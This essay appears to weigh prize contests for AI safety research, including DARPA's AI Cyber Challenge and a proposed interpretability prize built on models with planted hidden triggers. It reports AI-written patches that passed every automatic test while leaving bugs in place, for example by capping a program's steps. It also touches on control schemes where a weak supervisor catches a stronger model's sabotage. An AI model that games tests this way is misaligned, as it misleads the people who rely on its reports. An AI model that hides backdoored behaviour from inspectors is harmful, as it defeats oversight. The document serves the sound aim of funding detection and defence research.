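Delaney's July 2026 essay *AI safety prizes* favours prizes whose results a judge can easily check. He ranks compute verification (checking what a data centre's hardware is doing) first because engineers can already specify much of what they need. One idea, from the AI Futures Project, is to fit data centres with devices that let them run finished models but not train new ones. A sponsor could reward a working prototype that met limits on cost and quality, or promise to buy a fixed number of devices. Such a promise, like Gavi's vaccine commitment, would give the winner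 a customer.

Some prizes also suit interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for finding a hidden trigger in a model. They could check the answers because they had planted the trigger. But Delaney warns that a prize for one technique can quickly go out of date. His example is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into parts people can interpret. It has already lost favour.

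He places AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned, somewhere between hardware and alignment. Entrants might build a supervisor from a weak model, and the supervisor would have to use a fixed amount of computing to catch a stronger model's sabotage.

Delaney doubts that anyone can specify what "solving alignment" means. A sponsor could promise to pay billions of dollars if a diverse panel of researchers agreed that somebody had solved it. But he expects progress to come in many small steps, and a single prize at the end would not reward those steps as they happen.

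He also argues for prizes on financial grounds. A donor whose investments are growing fast can keep the prize money invested until somebody wins, and he thinks this could more than double the money. A reader replied that this helps only if the donor expects better returns than the entrants do. If everyone's money doubles in a year, an entrant values £2 million next year no more than £1 million today.

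### The price of a research hour

In 2022, Rethink Priorities spent about 16 hours investigating a much larger alignment prize and estimated that it would probably cost between $10 million and $2 billion. The low figure is for a failed pilot with a $1 million prize and running costs of ten times the prize, and the high figure allows for offering a $1 billion prize twice.

The investigation estimated what such a prize would buy by comparing it with the Millennium Prizes, which have offered $1 million for each of seven mathematical problems since 2000. It guessed that those prizes had drawn 7 million hours of work and that an alignment prize might draw a fortieth as many:

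7,000,000 ÷ 40 = 175,000 hours

$1 billion ÷ 175,000 ≈ $5,700 an hour

$100 million ÷ 175,000 ≈ $570 an hour

By the same rough method, 175,000 hours would have added about 5 percent to all the work ever done on AI safety. A researcher who costs $150,000 a year and works 2,000 hours costs $75 an hour, so even the cheaper prize is a very expensive way to buy research hours. A prize makes sense only if it attracts ideas or people that salaries would not.

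The comparison also suggests that money matters less than the calculation implies. The Millennium Prizes total $7 million, or $1 an hour on these figures, but mathematicians work on those problems largely for the prestige, and most already have salaries. For this reason, the investigation's author later thought the prizes were a poor baseline.

The prize lacked a good question. Rethink Priorities advised sponsors to wait for a question that nearly all alignment researchers accept, that appeals to the intended entrants and that has survived criticism from a sceptic. Delaney's list suggests that some candidate questions now exist, though mostly in hardware and testing rather than alignment theory.

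### The AI Grand Challenges Act

The U.S. Senate bill *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* would let a government agency, the National Science Foundation, choose the questions. The foundation would have a year to set up AI contests, which could cover any of 16 categories. Most categories are uses of AI, such as health and energy, but the last covers AI systems themselves, including their interpretability, robustness and safety. Each winner would receive at least $1 million. The bill specifically requires only one contest, on cancer, with at least $10 million for each winner, so the foundation could comply without ever holding a safety contest.

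The foundation would have to publish a precise problem, measures of success and a testing method for every contest. A contest could have several stages. The bill provides no money, so the foundation would have to ask other agencies, companies and non-profits for it. Winners would have to be American citizens, permanent residents or companies based in the United States, which would shut out most foreign teams. The foundation would report to Congress on each winning entry within 60 days and on the whole programme every two years. It would not have to find out what entrants did after the contest, although a survey after five years would cost little.

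The bill's sponsors introduced it in both chambers in February 2026, after a 2024 version failed to advance (FedScoop, *Lawmakers take another shot at NSF-run prizes*). In September the House version was still in committee (PolicySoup, *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026*, 2026). It was not among the ten AI bills that Babin presented to the House science committee that summer (*Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*).

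Another possible route for the idea is *The Great American AI Act* (Rep. Trahan's office), a draft of a much larger AI law that contains a section on federal grand challenges. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that its sponsors split the draft into 11 bills, and that in September one sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped to recombine them for a vote in December. *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (Vedomosti, 2026) reports that he wants to pass the package before the new Congress opens on 3 January 2027. Unfinished bills lapse then, and their sponsors have to start again.

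Federal agencies can hold AI contests without the bill. In October 2026 the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality opened one with $7.95 million in prizes, according to TechTarget's *AHRQ launches $8M health AI competition*.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The nearest precedent for a large safety prize is DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built software that finds and repairs security flaws in other programs without human help. Forty-two teams competed in the semifinal, and seven reached the final in August 2025. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the top three won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. DARPA (2024) had announced $29.5 million in prizes in total, so most of the money was for earlier stages.

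Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined the contest in detail. Each finalist received $85,000 worth of computing and $50,000 in credits for commercial language models. The organisers planted 63 flaws in copies of real programs. They modelled most of the flaws on old ones but wrote them afresh, so that a language model could not simply remember the answer. The scoring was mostly automatic:

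| What the software submitted | Points |
| --- | --- |
| An input that makes the program fail, proving the flaw exists | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that removes the flaw and leaves the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on whether somebody else's report of a flaw is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| A correct link between findings about the same flaw | Up to 7, or a loss of up to 7 if wrong |

Early submissions earned full points, and last-minute ones earned half. A team lost 6 percent of its score on a task if half its submissions were wrong, and 13 percent if 60 percent were wrong. The organisers tested each patch against the failing inputs from all the teams, so a patch that stopped only one of those inputs earned nothing. Three unscored rounds before the final let the organisers and the teams fix faults in their systems.

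The finalists together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found flaws that nobody had planted. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that independent engineers reproduced 27 of these, though the programs' maintainers did not consider all of them security problems.

Zhang and colleagues then checked how much of this needed new technology. Fuzzing, a standard method that feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until it fails, found 34 of the planted flaws. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding assistant, repaired 33 when the researchers gave it the failing inputs. A system that applied such basic methods reliably would have finished in the top three. Several finalists' more sophisticated software stopped working partway through the final, so the contest rewarded reliable engineering at least as much as new ideas.

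### What became of the tools

DARPA required teams to release their software as open source to receive prize money, and all seven finalists did. But *OSS-CRS*, a March 2026 paper by Chin, Kim and colleagues, reported that the released systems were still largely unusable outside the teams that had built them. The winning system needed more than 20 rented machines in a cloud environment that no longer existed. Researchers also could not easily combine one team's method for finding flaws with another's for repairing them.

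Chin and colleagues built a common framework, OSS-CRS, that runs without the contest's cloud environment. They moved the winning system onto it and found ten previously unknown flaws in eight open-source projects. In April the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, took on the framework as one of its projects (Diecks, 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*). By mid-2026 OpenSSF hosted a second tool from the contest and had accepted a third.

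Three of the finalists have gone on to report many more flaws in real software, according to Woeste:

FuzzingBrain: 62

Team Atlanta: 25

42-b3yond-6ug: 12 + 10 = 22

total: 109

That is about four times as many as all seven teams found during the contest. The figures come from organisations that promote the tools, but maintainers have confirmed 43 of FuzzingBrain's findings and fixed 36 of them, which is good evidence that the work is useful.

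A year after the final, the contest has active entrants and shared tools, but it's too early to say whether it has a lasting source of funding. After the final, the organisers offered another $1.4 million to teams that got their software into use in critical infrastructure. The three winners told CyberScoop that they would spend most of their prize money on further research or look for ways to sell the technology. Some of the work may therefore still depend on DARPA's money.

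DARPA could have avoided some of the delay by requiring teams to show, before the final, that their software ran on ordinary machines, because the right to use a program is of little help to someone who cannot get it to run.

### Objections and replies

A prize for alignment research may have no clear win condition. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center told Rethink Priorities that outsiders were unlikely to put much work into a contest if winning meant that five alignment researchers liked the entry. His organisation's ELK contest drew plenty of entries under fairly similar rules, but most took weeks or less. For work that takes years, sponsors can choose a smaller problem with a known answer, as DARPA did by planting flaws, but this leaves out the hardest part of alignment, where nobody knows the answer.

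Precise rules bring a different problem, since entrants can satisfy a rule without serving its purpose. Zhang and colleagues inspected 53 Claude Code patches that had passed every automatic test and found that 20 were wrong. Some stopped a program from running forever by limiting its number of steps, which left the underlying mistake in place. A later review of 630 AI-written patches, which Diecks cites, found that 20 to 40 percent were wrong in ways that only people caught. Sponsors can afford to have people inspect the leading entries before paying, since Zhang and colleagues needed only two person-weeks to check 110 patches.

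Delaney points out that rivals have reason to hide early results and failed experiments, so they repeat one another's work. In the AI Cyber Challenge, for example, all seven finalists separately built software to track their spending on language models. Their code was released after the final, too late to prevent the duplication. A sponsor can provide the common software at the start. It can also pay for partial results and informative failures on condition that teams publish them.

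People without savings or an employer can't work for a year on the chance of a prize. Delaney proposes adding some push funding, but then the sponsor has to pick recipients in advance. An open qualifying round largely solves this, because teams earn their funding with results. It still excludes people who can't afford to prepare for it, so it should be short and cheap to enter.

Rethink Priorities also worried that newcomers trying to make AI safer might find ways to make it more powerful, and it had no firm remedy. Interpretability carries this risk because understanding how a model works may help someone build a better one. Security tools can also help attackers. A sponsor can reduce the danger by rewarding only the detection and removal of harmful behaviour, and by delaying the release of risky methods. The remaining risk is probably small for a contest with a few dozen teams, given how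 much frontier labs already spend on making their models more capable.

### A five-year prize for interpretability

The following design combines these replies with the features that seemed to help earlier contests. All the figures are illustrative.

1. Each year the organisers prepare 60 language models. In 40 they plant a hidden behaviour, such as writing insecure code whenever a request contains a certain three-word phrase. They leave the other 20 clean.
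2. Teams submit a program, and the organisers run it on their own machines without an internet connection. No team sees the test models before the round ends.
3. The program earns 1 point for an input that triggers a hidden behaviour and 2 more for altering the model so that the behaviour disappears and its other abilities survive. It loses 1 point for accusing a clean model.
4. People inspect the leading entries. Teams then publish their code, and the organisers release that year's models and make new ones by different methods.
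5. After the fifth round, a funder named at the start supports five groups for three more years. At least one of them must never have competed.

A program that finds 20 triggers, repairs 10 models and wrongly flags 4 clean ones scores 20 + (2 × 10) − 4 = 36 out of a possible 120. Guessing triggers would be impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000³, or 125 trillion, three-word phrases. A program that tried 1,000 a second would need about 4,000 years to test them all on one model.

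| | Each year | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stipends for eight teams, $500,000 each | $4 million | $20 million |
| Prizes of $500,000, $300,000 and $200,000 | $1 million | $5 million |
| Computing | $0.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Test models, inspection and staff | $1.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Follow-on grants in years 6 to 8, five at $600,000 | $3 million | $9 million |
| Total | | $44 million |

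Prizes make up 11 percent of the total, close to their share of DARPA's spending on the 2005 desert race.

Suppose that 20 teams enter, and that a team of four full-time researchers costs $600,000 a year. If each of the eight funded teams has a 10 percent chance of winning each prize, its year looks like this:

expected prize money = 0.1 × ($500,000 + $300,000 + $200,000) = $100,000

expected balance = $500,000 + $100,000 − $600,000 = $0

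The average funded team breaks even, but it has a 70 percent chance of winning nothing in any one year. If each year's result is independent, its chance of winning nothing in all five years is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, which would leave it $500,000 short. In practice the same strong teams would probably keep winning, so more of the other teams would go all five years without a prize. A university could cover that loss more easily than an independent group could, so a sponsor that wants independent groups should move some of the prize money into stipends.

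The 12 unfunded teams would share the remaining 20 percent of the prize money, or about $17,000 each. To give them a better reason to enter, the organisers could transfer two stipends a year from the weakest funded teams to the best unfunded ones. An unfunded team's chance of a stipend would then be worth 2/12 × $500,000, or about $83,000, which is about five times its expected prize money. However, the funded teams would be less sure of keeping their stipends.

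After the last round, each follow-on grant would cover a team's full cost, so *b* would equal *c* in the entrant's calculation and even a little fame would make it worthwhile to continue. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, has a reason to fund the grants because it could use tools for inspecting models. According to Vedomosti, the pending House package would give it $100 million a year, of which the grants would take 3 percent. But that money would run only from 2027 to 2029, and a contest starting in 2027 would not need follow-on grants until 2032. A foundation would therefore have to guarantee them, preferably by setting the money aside before the first round. Delaney likewise advises sponsors to hold prize money with an institution that is very unlikely to go bankrupt.

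The prize could fail even if everybody gets paid, because teams might learn to detect the traces that planting leaves in a model and miss harmful behaviour that arises in ordinary training. The AI Cyber Challenge had a check against this, because its systems also found real flaws that maintainers could confirm. Nobody has a comparable list of hidden behaviours in commercial models. The organisers could have outside groups plant some of the behaviours by secret methods, but the test would still include only planted behaviours.

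The prize might also move existing safety researchers from one topic to another without adding any. Rethink Priorities quotes a colleague who thought that most entrants would have to be new to alignment for a prize to be worthwhile. The organisers could test for this by awarding the last few stipends by lottery among teams with nearly equal qualifying scores, then following the winners and losers of the lottery for ten years. The comparison would be rough with so few teams, but the two groups would have been chosen at random, and none of the earlier contests allows a comparison of that kind.

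### If an AI system wins first

Entrants would certainly use AI systems, and an ordinary commercial one might soon beat every specialised program. In the AI Cyber Challenge study, Claude Code's attempts to repair the planted flaws cost about $120 in model fees, using a model released in February 2025. Frontier models have improved greatly since then, and they mastered the ARC Prize's games in little more than five months. In a five-year contest, one of them could plausibly take first place by the second or third round.

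A sponsor that wanted only a tool for finding hidden behaviour would be satisfied to get one sooner than expected. A sponsor that wanted a research community would lose more, because teams would have less reason to spend years on their own methods and students might conclude that the subject was finished.

Safety research also particularly needs people who understand the work. If one AI system reports that another has no hidden behaviour, somebody has to judge whether to believe it. The wrong patches had passed every automatic test, and it took human reviewers to find them. Delaney expects that advanced AI could eventually help judge prizes, which would save experts' time but make it more important that some people could check the AI's judgments.

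The organisers could prepare for this by entering a standard AI agent in every round. Zhang and colleagues recommend that organisers enter systems of their own, so that researchers can see what the teams' methods add. The interpretability prize could also pay teams only for improvement over the standard agent. If the agent scored 80 points and the best team scored 86, the prize would pay the team for six points. If no team beat the agent, that year's prize money would go to people who built harder test models or found mistakes in the agent's reports, while the stipends and follow-on grants continued.

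The community would then be mostly people who test and check AI inspectors, and by 2031 such a community may be more useful than another program for finding triggers. But the sponsor would have to publish this rule before the first round. Otherwise, teams that had planned five years of work around the original prizes would have the same complaint as John Harrison, who said the terms changed after he had met them.
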